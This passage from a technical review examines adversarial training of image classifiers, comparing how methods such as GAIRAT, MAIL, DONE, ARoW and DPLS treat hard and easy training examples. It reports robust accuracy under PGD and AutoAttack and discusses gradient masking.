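| Attack size | Robust error, trained on easy examples | Robust error, trained on hard examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 12.3 points |
| 1 | 21.2% | 50.0% | 28.8 points |
| 2 | 57.9% | 84.1% | 26.2 points |

According to a corollary, the difference grows with the attack size. In this example it grows only up to an attack size of 1.4 and then shrinks, because both errors approach 100%. For moderate attacks, the corollary matches the experiments, in which hard images did more harm at larger attack budgets.

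The theorem compares training only on hard examples with training only on easy ones. It doesn't cover the usual case of adding hard examples to a training set that already contains easy ones. When Liu and colleagues started with the 10,000 easiest images and added progressively harder ones, the best robust accuracy during training improved, though training then had to be stopped early to keep the benefit.

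For neural networks, they prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply a network's output can change with its input. The bound rises as the training examples get harder and as the budget grows. They couldn't compute the constant itself, but they estimated an upper bound. At a budget of 8/255, this estimate was about 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. Neither bound establishes how sharply the output changes near a test image.

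### Do successful methods avoid the hard images?

Liu and colleagues also re-examined methods that reduce robust overfitting, and argue that these methods work by not forcing the network to fit hard images. Instance-wise adversarial training gives each training image its own perturbation budget. Harder images tended to get smaller budgets, and the correlation between difficulty and budget had a magnitude of 0.884. Self-adaptive training replaces the labels with a running average of the network's own predictions, and it gave hard images much less weight. TRADES pulls the network's output on an attacked image towards its output on the clean one. For a hard image, the clean output is often wrong and therefore easier to match than the true label.

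These comparisons show that the methods push the network less to fit hard images, but not that this is why they work. Pushing less can also greatly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues proposed weighting each image by the probability that the network gives its correct class under attack. This helped in fast training, which uses few attack steps and epochs. But when Lee and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' code with standard adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 21.93%, and clean accuracy from 86.75% to 25.91%. One possible reason is that an image the network gets badly wrong receives almost no weight, so the network never learns it.

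### The case against small-loss images

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and removed images according to their current loss under attack. Removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated robust overfitting, but removing large-loss images from epoch 100 onwards did not.

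This result need not contradict the other studies, because an image with a small loss is not always easy. Yu and colleagues split the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. Many images in that group are hard by the measures of Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, because the network learns them late.

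For example, an image might have a loss of 2.5 for the first 100 epochs and 0.3 for the next 100. Its average loss is 1.4, so the difficulty score of Liu and colleagues would rank it as harder than an image that stays at 0.3 throughout. Yu and colleagues would count both as small-loss images after epoch 100.

The experiment that removed small-loss images also limited how closely the network could fit any image, because an image left training whenever its loss fell below a threshold. Robust overfitting comes from fitting the training set too closely, so this limit would probably have eliminated it whichever images were responsible.

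Yu and colleagues used the finding to design a training method that keeps every image but raises the loss of those below a threshold, which they set at 1.5 for CIFAR-10. With cross-entropy, an image's loss is below 1.5 when the network gives the correct class a probability above about 22%, so the network may still misclassify some images below the threshold.

They tried raising the loss in two ways, by multiplying it by a factor and by shifting the network's weights in a direction that makes the small-loss images harder to classify. The table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 at its best point in training, and at the end under AutoAttack.

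| Training method | Best, 20-step PGD | Best, AutoAttack | End of training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.29% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Multiplying the loss | 56.90% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Shifting the weights | 58.48% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Multiplying the loss seemed to raise robust accuracy by nearly five points under PGD but lowered it by almost 20 under AutoAttack. Shifting the weights gave a real gain of 2.7 points at the best checkpoint and nearly eliminated the decline late in training. Yu and colleagues measured both methods on the whole test set, so the gain could have come from either the easy or the hard half.

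### Can the accounts be reconciled?

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they removed different images at different times.

| Study | Images removed | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Atypical | From the start | Typical test images more robust at the end |
| Lee and colleagues | Hardest 20%, by number of mistakes | Late in training | Best robust accuracy slightly higher |
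| Liu and colleagues | Hardest, by average loss | From the start | Best robust accuracy lower |
| Yu and colleagues | Large current loss | From epoch 100 | Robust overfitting remains |
| Yu and colleagues | Small current loss | From the start | No robust overfitting |

The results in the second and third rows can both hold if hard images help early in training and do harm late. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of images they removed, they trained on the whole set until epoch 90 and then took the hard ones out. Robust accuracy rose as the share removed increased to about 20%, then began to decline. Liu and colleagues left the hard images out from the beginning, so their networks missed any benefit of training on them before the learning rate drops.

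The fourth row is harder to explain, because if fitting hard images causes the decline, removing large-loss images at epoch 100 should have prevented it. The decline probably still occurred because many images of middling difficulty remained, and the network fitted those late instead. The other studies support this. Xu and colleagues still saw some decline on CIFAR-100 after removing every atypical image, and Liu and colleagues avoided it entirely only when they trained on the easiest fifth of CIFAR-10. The harm probably comes from fitting any image that the network can learn only once the learning rate is low, with the hardest images being the clearest case.

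Robust accuracy on hard test images is not reported separately for any of the CIFAR-10 removal experiments. The closest evidence is from the CIFAR-100 run, where robust accuracy on atypical test images was 7.7% before the network overfitted and 8.3% afterwards. Preventing that overfitting would have kept about eight percentage points of robust accuracy on typical images but made almost no difference on atypical ones.

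## Does giving hard examples more weight make them more robust?

Giving hard images more weight in adversarial training raises robust accuracy under PGD, but most of the gain disappears under AutoAttack. Heavy weighting can also leave a model less robust than before. Milder weighting has done better. With one such method, the harder part of the CIFAR-10 test set became slightly more robust under AutoAttack, though the very hardest images did not.

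### The weighted objective

Ordinary adversarial training averages the worst-case losses of all n training images. Reweighting first multiplies each loss by a weight w_i:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i),\qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

An image with a weight of 3 influences training as much as three copies of it would. The weights must average 1, so giving some images more weight means giving others less.

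*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced the GAIRAT method, justifies unequal weights by the limited capacity of networks. Networks as large as ResNet-50 fit clean CIFAR-10 images completely, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training they still made errors on attacked training images. The paper argues that a network's capacity should be used for images near the decision boundary, because they determine where the boundary lies.

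Cross-entropy loss already gives hard images larger gradients, but the paper argues that adversarial training teaches a network to prevent large losses, so the loss alone no longer separates important images from unimportant ones well enough. However, Lee and colleagues found that robust test accuracy starts to fall just as the network begins to fit the hard training images, so giving those images more weight could also reduce robustness.

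### Three ways to set the weights

GAIRAT counts the PGD steps during which the network still classifies an image correctly. If κ is that count and K is the number of steps in the attack, the weight before rescaling is

$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

where λ is a setting that makes the weights more equal as it grows. With λ = 0 and a ten-step attack, the formula gives these weights.

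| Steps the image survives | Weight before rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0 (misclassified without an attack) | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.018 |
| 10 (never fooled) | 0.00005 |

GAIRAT gives an image that the network already misclassifies about 22,000 times the weight of one that stays correctly classified throughout the attack. In a batch with two images of the first kind and eight of the second, rescaling gives the two a weight of 5 each and the other eight almost nothing. Training begins with a burn-in period of equal weights, because an untrained network's boundary is a poor guide to which images are hard. The paper notes that a method could discard outliers, but GAIRAT gives every misclassified image a large weight, even if its label is wrong.

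Counting steps is a crude way to measure distance from the boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, show an image that survived 50 steps of PGD, although a version with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the network in about 15. Their method, MAIL, uses the network's output probabilities instead. The probabilistic margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class:

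$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y - \max_{j\neq y} p_j,\qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

If an attacked image gets a probability of 0.2 for its correct class and 0.7 for another, its probabilistic margin is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The setting γ controls how sharply the weight falls as the margin rises, and β controls where it falls. Wang and colleagues chose γ = 10 and β = −0.5 for PGD training, and γ = 2 and β = 0 for TRADES, where the weight applies only to the term that compares clean and attacked outputs.

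| Probabilistic margin under attack | Weight with PGD training | Weight with TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| −0.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

PGD training gives most of the weight to images that the network confidently misclassifies, and very little to images right on the decision boundary. With TRADES, no image can have more than about seven times the weight of another.

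GAIRAT and MAIL both choose a weighting function by hand. DONE, from Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, derives one from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst plausible mix of the data instead of the average mix. A second adversary chooses the weights, which here add up to 1, to make the total loss as high as possible, but pays a penalty for making them unequal:

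$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ell_i - r\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\log(n w_i)$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss of image i under attack and r sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one image to another can't raise the total, so ℓ_i − r log(n w_i) must be the same for every image. It follows that w_i is proportional to exp(ℓ_i / r). Putting these weights back into the objective gives

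$$\min_{\theta}\; r\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/r}\right)$$

Suppose a batch has two images, with losses of 0.5 and 2.

| r | Weight of the image with loss 0.5 | Weight of the image with loss 2 | Ratio | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 82% | 4.5 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 43% | 57% | 1.35 | 1.31 |

The objective lies between the average loss, 1.25, and the highest loss, 2. A large r brings it close to ordinary adversarial training, while an r near zero puts all the weight on the image with the highest loss.

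For cross-entropy loss, exp(ℓ) is 1/p, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class, so DONE's weight is proportional to p^(−1/r). A mislabelled image with p = 0.001 therefore gets 1,000 times as much weight as an image with p = 1 when r = 1, but only about four times as much when r = 5.

### A tail of examples or a tail of perturbations

DONE is a smooth version of a tail objective, which minimises the average loss over only the share of cases with the highest loss. The cases can be different images or different perturbations of the same image. The table below shows two invented images, each under four perturbations.

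| Image | Losses under the four perturbations | Worst loss | Average of the two worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| B | 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.40 |

Only a tail objective over examples shifts training effort from easy images to hard ones. It takes each image's worst loss and trains on the half of the images where that loss is highest, which here means A alone. A tail objective over perturbations averages each image's two worst losses and trains on A and B equally. It trains for robustness to most perturbations rather than all of them, and B appears harder than A because its average is higher.

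A strict tail objective over examples that kept only the highest-loss fifth of CIFAR-10 would resemble training on the 10,000 hardest images alone, which left robust accuracy near chance. The two differ because a tail objective reselects its images as the losses change, but the similarity is still a reason to prefer a smooth version with a fairly large r.

### Gains on the weakest classes under PGD

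Sow and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training, GAIRAT and MAIL on CIFAR-10 with three versions of DONE, which differ in how they compute the training attack. The paper reports robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for the whole test set and for the three classes where it was lowest. Each class has 1,000 test images, so these figures also give the average for the other seven classes. Ordinary adversarial training scored 49.29% overall and 28.35% on the lowest three, so its average on the other seven is (10 × 49.29 − 3 × 28.35) / 7 = 58.3%.

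| Method | PGD, all classes | PGD, three weakest | PGD, other seven | Gap | AutoAttack, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.29% | 28.35% | 58.3% | 29.9 points | 45.22% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 37.45% | 62.3% | 24.8 points | 41.10% |
| MAIL | 55.12% | 37.30% | 62.8% | 25.5 points | 44.08% |
| DONE-GD | 57.65% | 40.13% | 65.2% | 25.0 points | 45.58% |
| DONE-PGD | 58.71% | 40.27% | 66.6% | 26.3 points | 44.41% |
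| DONE-ADAM | 58.51% | 40.36% | 66.3% | 25.9 points | 44.20% |

Under PGD, DONE-GD raises robust accuracy by 11.8 points on the three weakest classes and by 6.9 points on the other seven, so the gap narrows without making the stronger classes less robust.

Sow and colleagues describe this as better robustness on the "weakest data points", but they measured robustness by class. Both weak and strong classes contain a mix of easy and hard images, so the gap between classes isn't the gap between the easy and hard halves. Some later methods set weights by class from the start. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies distributionally robust optimisation to class weights, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) combines its own method with larger weights for hard classes.

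Under AutoAttack, DONE-GD's average gain shrinks from 8.4 points to 0.36, and the other two versions of DONE fall below ordinary adversarial training, as do GAIRAT and MAIL.

Sow and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for the weakest classes, but the average gain of 0.36 points is too small for both the three weakest classes and the other seven to have gained much, as they did under PGD. It amounts to 36 of the 10,000 test images. If neither group became less robust, the three weakest gained at most 36 of their 3,000 images, or 1.2 points. If they really gained 11.8 points, the other seven must have lost about 4.5.

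DONE did better on some other datasets. Under AutoAttack, its best version beat ordinary adversarial training by 2.9 points on SVHN and 2.0 points on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, but was 0.1 points worse on German traffic signs. These gains are also averages. DONE changes the training attack as well as the weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

### How a model can look robust to PGD

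GAIRAT is the clearest example of a robustness gain that depends on the attack used. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained it on CIFAR-10 without extra data and attacked it with PGD after multiplying the network's output scores by 10. This scaling doesn't change the network's predictions, but it does change the gradient that the attack follows.

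| Attack | Adversarial training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| The same, scores multiplied by 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| PGD, 40 steps, five restarts | 46.08% | 50.32% |
| The same, scores multiplied by 10 | 49.96% | 43.27% |

Scaling made the attack weaker against ordinary adversarial training but much stronger against GAIRAT. When each model is judged by its lowest robust accuracy, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead of ordinary adversarial training to about three points behind. Running PGD for 200 small steps had hardly lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy, so a longer attack of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

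This is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop leading an attack to perturbations that exist. Hitaj and colleagues say that scaling strengthens the gradient. But PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its size matters only if it rounds to zero. A change in direction is a more likely explanation. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

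where z_k is the network's score for class k and p_k the probability it gives that class. The attack therefore pushes the image toward every wrong class at once, in proportion to their probabilities, although it needs to reach only one of them.

Suppose the correct class has a score of 1.0, the closest wrong class 0.8 and the other eight 0.3 each. The closest wrong class supplies only 17% of the total weight in this sum, so the attack is directed mostly at classes it is unlikely to reach. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises that share to 95%.

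GAIRAT probably produces scores this close together because it gives almost no weight to images that survive its training attack, so little in training pushes the network to become more confident about them. Ordinary adversarial training keeps pushing that confidence up, so its scores are already far enough apart, and scaling them only makes the gradient vanish.

Results from other attacks fit this explanation. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack compares the correct class only with the strongest wrong class. Wang and colleagues found that a GAIRAT network's accuracy was 39.86% under CW, compared with 54.81% under PGD, while a network trained with ordinary adversarial training was slightly more accurate under CW than under PGD. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks also target one chosen wrong class at a time, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

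Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack themselves, but others did. Each row below compares GAIRAT with the same paper's own adversarially trained network.

| Source and network | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 44.90% | 33.35% |
| Wang and colleagues, wide network | 48.46% | 40.30% |
| Sow and colleagues | 45.22% | 41.10% |

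The AutoAttack result that Sow and colleagues report for GAIRAT may be too high. It is almost eight points above Wang and colleagues' result for ResNet-18, even though the two papers report identical clean and PGD results.

### Weighting within each image

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) also measured a large drop in robust accuracy in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. Their ResNet-18 scored 48.57% under AutoAttack after ordinary adversarial training and 32.57% after GAIRAT, a net loss of 1,600 robust test images. Much of that loss must have come from the easy half. If the hard half started at 20%, for example, it could have lost at most 1,000 robust images, so the easy half accounted for at least 600 of the net losses. GAIRAT could therefore narrow the gap under a strong attack merely by making easy examples less robust.

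Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. First, GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images weights below 0.2, so they had little influence on training. Second, the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD differed considerably from the 10,000 most vulnerable to CW, so an image that looks safe under PGD may lose the weight it needs against CW. Robust accuracy under CW still fell when GAIRAT used CW as the training attack.

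Raina and Gales found that different attacks rank images in much the same order on undefended classifiers. The disagreement here suggests that a difficulty ranking based on one attack is less reliable for adversarially trained networks.

Gao and colleagues' alternative, LRAT, creates a PGD version and a CW version of each image and weights the two separately, instead of moving weight between images according to a single attack. The PGD version's weight is 2√(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It is 0.63 when p is 0.9 and 1.90 when p is 0.1, a ratio of only 3. LRAT also sets a minimum total weight for each image, so that none drops out of training.

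| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| LRAT | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

LRAT avoids GAIRAT's losses, but under AutoAttack it is no better than giving every image the same weight. The minimum weight seems to matter most. Without it, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.80%, while a variant that gives the minimum weight to the PGD version of each image reached 48.90%.

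MAIL's results also favour mild weights. Wang and colleagues trained each network five times and reported the averages below, with 100 steps of PGD.

| Method | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: AutoAttack | Wide network: PGD | Wide network: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.91% | 44.90% | 49.43% | 48.46% |
| PGD training with MAIL | 55.25% | 44.22% | 58.86% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 48.10% | 54.88% | 53.40% |
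| TRADES with MAIL | 53.68% | 50.60% | 57.40% | 53.90% |

The steep weights used with PGD training raised robust accuracy only against the PGD attack, while the gentler weights used with TRADES raised it by 2.5 and 0.5 points against AutoAttack. TRADES itself may explain some of the difference, because it keeps an unweighted loss on every clean image. MAIL also lowered the clean accuracy of TRADES by more than two points on both networks, so part of the robust gain may come from the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

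### Stronger regularisation for less robust images

ARoW, from Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, also builds on TRADES. For each image x with label y and attacked version x̂, its loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}}(x,y) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(\hat{x})\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the clean one. TRADES penalises this difference equally for all images. ARoW multiplies the penalty by the probability that the network gives to wrong classes under attack. An image with a probability of 0.9 for its correct class gets a factor of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 1.8. All clean images still count equally in the first term.

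The factor comes from an upper bound on robust error. A network can misclassify an attacked image only if p, the probability it gives the correct class, is at most one half. Among images whose answer changes under attack, the bound therefore counts only those that meet this condition. Yang, Kong and Kim replace the yes-or-no condition with the smooth factor 2(1 − p), which a network can learn from. They also replace the count of changed answers with the KL term, which isn't an upper bound on that count, so the final loss is no longer guaranteed to bound robust error.

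On CIFAR-10 with a wide network, ARoW had a robust accuracy of 55.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.31% for TRADES, and a clean accuracy of 87.65%, compared with 85.86%. Some of the gain comes from label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct answer slightly below 1. ARoW's advantage under AutoAttack is 0.49 points when both methods use label smoothing and 0.70 points when neither does.

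Yang, Kong and Kim also report results by difficulty. They sorted the test images into four groups by the probability that a separate PGD-trained network gave to the correct class under attack. The comparisons are fair because the ranking didn't come from either of the methods being compared, although a single network's ranking is noisy. The table shows how many images each model classified correctly under attack.

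| Probability of the correct class | TRADES, PGD | ARoW, PGD | MART, AutoAttack | ARoW, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | 150 | 148 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | 729 | 865 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | 962 | 984 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | 3,515 | 3,530 |

Under PGD, ARoW's largest relative gain over TRADES is in the least robust group, where it protects 40 more images, or 13%. But a gain under PGD is weak evidence of robustness. Assuming the two ARoW columns describe the same network, AutoAttack broke 209 of the 357 images that withstood PGD in the least robust group and none in the most robust group. More than half of all the additional failures were in the least robust group. PGD therefore overestimates robustness mainly on the hardest images, which is also a reason to doubt DONE's gains on its weakest classes.

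Under AutoAttack, ARoW was no better than MART on the least robust images, but it protected 136 more images than MART in the next group. Together, these two lower groups make up roughly the harder half of the test set. The separate network failed on about 42% of images under PGD, and nearly all of those belong in the lower groups. ARoW protected 4,556 images in the upper groups under PGD, so the lower groups contain at most 54% of the test set.

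ARoW's net gain of 134 images in these two groups is then about 2.5 to 3 percentage points, while its gain of 37 images in the upper groups is less than one point. The gap narrows under a strong attack because robust accuracy on the harder images improves.

But MART is a weak baseline. In the same paper's main comparison, MART's average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.84%, about 2.5 points below TRADES. Yang, Kong and Kim compared ARoW with TRADES only under PGD when they broke results down by group, so the gain over TRADES could be smaller or come from different images.

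### Attacking only some of the images

Another option is to attack only the hard images during training and leave the rest unperturbed. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 classes of ImageNet in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*. They ranked training images by the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions, averaged over the epochs of training. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes.

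Attacking half of the training images gave almost the same robust accuracy as attacking all of them, measured with AutoAttack on the whole test set. Attacking the hardest images worked much better than attacking the easiest, but attacking randomly chosen images worked about as well as attacking the hardest on all three datasets. Losch and colleagues conclude that the variety of attacked images probably matters more than their closeness to the decision boundary.

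Without the comparison with random images, the advantage over easy images would suggest that hard images deserve special attention. Raina and Gales did find that attacking the most attackable images worked better than attacking random ones, but they tested only with PGD, so their result is weaker evidence.

Hard images are also far more useful here than when a network trains on them alone, because Losch and colleagues kept all the other images in the training set without attacking them. The network could still learn what each class looks like from the clean easy images.

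Robustness also spread between classes. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cats in CIFAR-10 during training, robust accuracy on the other nine classes averaged 37.8%, compared with almost zero without adversarial training. Attacking only the cars gave 17.1%. Cats are among the hardest classes and cars among the easiest, so training on attacked examples from a hard class seems to make other classes more robust than training on those from an easy class. These tests limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation to 0.5, so the figures aren't comparable with those at 8/255.

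However, hard classes receive less of it. The last column below gives each class's average robust accuracy over the nine networks for which Losch and colleagues attacked a single other class.

| Class | All classes attacked | Only one other class attacked, average |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 41% | 7% |
| Deer | 60% | 11% |
| Bird | 53% | 18% |
| Dog | 53% | 18% |
| Frog | 77% | 21% |
| Truck | 81% | 48% |
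| Car | 85% | 55% |

Cars reach about two-thirds of their full robust accuracy when the network never sees an attacked car in training, while cats reach about a sixth. Frogs are an exception, because they are easy to protect directly but gain little from attacks on other classes. Attacking only cats during training raised their robust accuracy to 50%, compared with 41% when every class was attacked. Part of that rise may come from a shortcut, since a network that sees perturbations only on cats can learn to treat signs of a perturbation as evidence of a cat. Attacking only cats also reduced robust accuracy from 53% to 25% on dogs and from 60% to 16% on deer.

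## Who gains when training asks less of the hard examples?

Adversarial training can also use smaller perturbations, softer labels or lower weights for hard images. These changes often raise clean accuracy, and one method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), also raises average robust accuracy by about two points under a strong attack. The few results reported separately for easy and hard images are mixed, but hard images gain clean accuracy more reliably than robustness.

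### A smaller budget for hard images

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a perturbation budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. In their example, some pictures of deer fall within the budget around a picture of a bird, so a network that learns to predict "bird" for every image in that range will misclassify those deer.

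Their method therefore gives each training image its own budget and updates it every epoch. If the current budget is e, the program first attacks the image with a budget of e + γ, where γ is a fixed step. If the network withstands that attack, e + γ becomes the candidate. If not, the program tries e, and if the network fails there too, it takes e − γ. The stored budget then moves part of the way towards the candidate:

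$$e_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,e + \beta\,e_{\text{candidate}}$$

With e = 8, γ = 2 and β = 0.1, the new budget is 8.2, 8.0 or 7.8. For about the first ten epochs on CIFAR, all images share one budget, because an untrained network fails on almost every image and the budgets would collapse. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack enter the loss unperturbed.

The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, using 1,000 steps of PGD.

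| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy: fixed, adaptive | Robust accuracy: fixed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20%, 87.26% | 42.36%, 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 86.85%, 91.34% | 44.84%, 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11%, 63.90% | 19.91%, 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | 59.58%, 68.80% | 25.49%, 24.36% |

Clean accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points, while robust accuracy fell in three of the four cases. In the fourth, robust accuracy rose, but accuracy under attacks made on a separately trained copy of the network fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. That gain is therefore doubtful, and it could not be checked with AutoAttack, which did not exist yet.

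The ImageNet results suggest which images gained. The fixed budget was 16/255, and the attack had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is much harder than making it predict any wrong class.

| Budget at test time | ResNet-50, fixed budget | ResNet-50, adaptive budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
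| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

Asking less of the hard examples moved robustness from images with large margins in the fixed-budget network to images that network misclassified even without an attack. The adaptive network classified 61.52% of the images correctly under attack at 4/255, whereas the fixed-budget network classified only 50.99% correctly without an attack. For at least 10.5% of the images, therefore, the fixed-budget network was wrong without an attack and the adaptive network was right under one. At 16/255, the adaptive network lost robustness on at least 13% of the images, which had large margins in the fixed-budget network.

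Training at a smaller fixed budget would probably produce some of the same shift. But when Balaji and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255, the adaptive networks had a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to PGD than the fixed-budget networks.

The update rule lowers an image's budget whenever an attack succeeds, even if the budget isn't too large. Lowering it is right for an image of a bird that a small change can turn into a deer. But attacks also succeed on clear images of rare kinds, because the network hasn't yet learned to classify them robustly. Lowering the budget for these images gives them less protection in training.

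Margin-maximising training looks similar but pushes in a different direction. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, set each image's budget to its current margin, so the training attack takes it just to the decision boundary. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) gives the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\; d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; \beta\sum_{j\in S^-} L(\theta, x_j,y_j)$$

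where S⁺ contains the images the network classifies correctly, S⁻ the ones it gets wrong, d is the margin and d_max an upper limit. Suppose three images have margins of 2, 6 and 14 and the limit is 12. They contribute 10, 6 and 0 to the first sum. Widening either of the first two margins by 1 lowers the objective by 1, while widening the third changes nothing. Hard images get small perturbations, but the objective keeps pushing their margins outwards and stops working on the easiest ones.

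### A softer label

A trainer can also change the label that the network is trained to match, instead of changing the attack. Self-adaptive training blends each label with the network's predictions during training. If each update keeps 90% of the old label and the network steadily gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, the label's value for that class falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten updates. The rest goes to the other classes that the network predicts. This can repair a wrong label, but it can also move a correct label towards the network's mistake.

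DPLS, which Lee and colleagues propose, ignores the network's preferred wrong answer and uses only the image's difficulty. It works as follows:

1. Train adversarially until epoch 90, counting the network's mistakes on each clean image.
2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has s = 0 and the hardest s = 1.
3. Give the correct class a label value of 1 − (1 − λ)s, and divide the remainder equally among the other classes.
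4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels.

The setting λ is the label value that the hardest image keeps for its correct class. Lee and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If the easiest image has 2 mistakes and the hardest has 82, an image with 42 mistakes has s = 0.5.

| Image | s | Label value for the correct class | Value for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
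| Middling | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.028 |
| Hardest | 1 | 0.50 | 0.056 |

Most images are much closer to the easy end than to the middle. The average label value on CIFAR-10 was 0.897, which corresponds to s = 0.21.

A network that matches the hardest image's new label still classifies it correctly, because the label gives the correct class 0.50 and each other class only 0.056. The new label does change how hard training pushes on the correct class's score. With cross-entropy loss, that push equals the label value minus the predicted probability.

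| Predicted probability of the correct class | Push with the original label | Push with the softened label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The network still learns from the hardest image, but less than half as strongly at the start, and training stops raising the network's confidence on that image at 50%.

Lee and colleagues also try to prove, in a two-class model, that smoothing should be proportional to difficulty, but their proof doesn't establish this. They minimise a quantity that is linear in each example's label value, so at the minimum every value is at one end of the permitted range of 0.5 to 1. At 1 the example keeps its full label, and at 0.5 the label carries no information about the class. The model therefore supports dropping examples beyond some threshold, and the case for gradual smoothing rests on the experiments.

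### DPLS under a strong attack

Lee and colleagues trained wide networks with PGD at 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack. They compared DPLS with removing the hardest 10% of images and with uniform smoothing, which softens every label equally.

| Dataset | PGD training | Uniform smoothing | Hardest 10% removed | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 51.99% | 52.56% | 54.03% |
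| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 27.67% | 28.05% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 38.44% | 40.87% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 32.05% | 33.15% | 34.75% |

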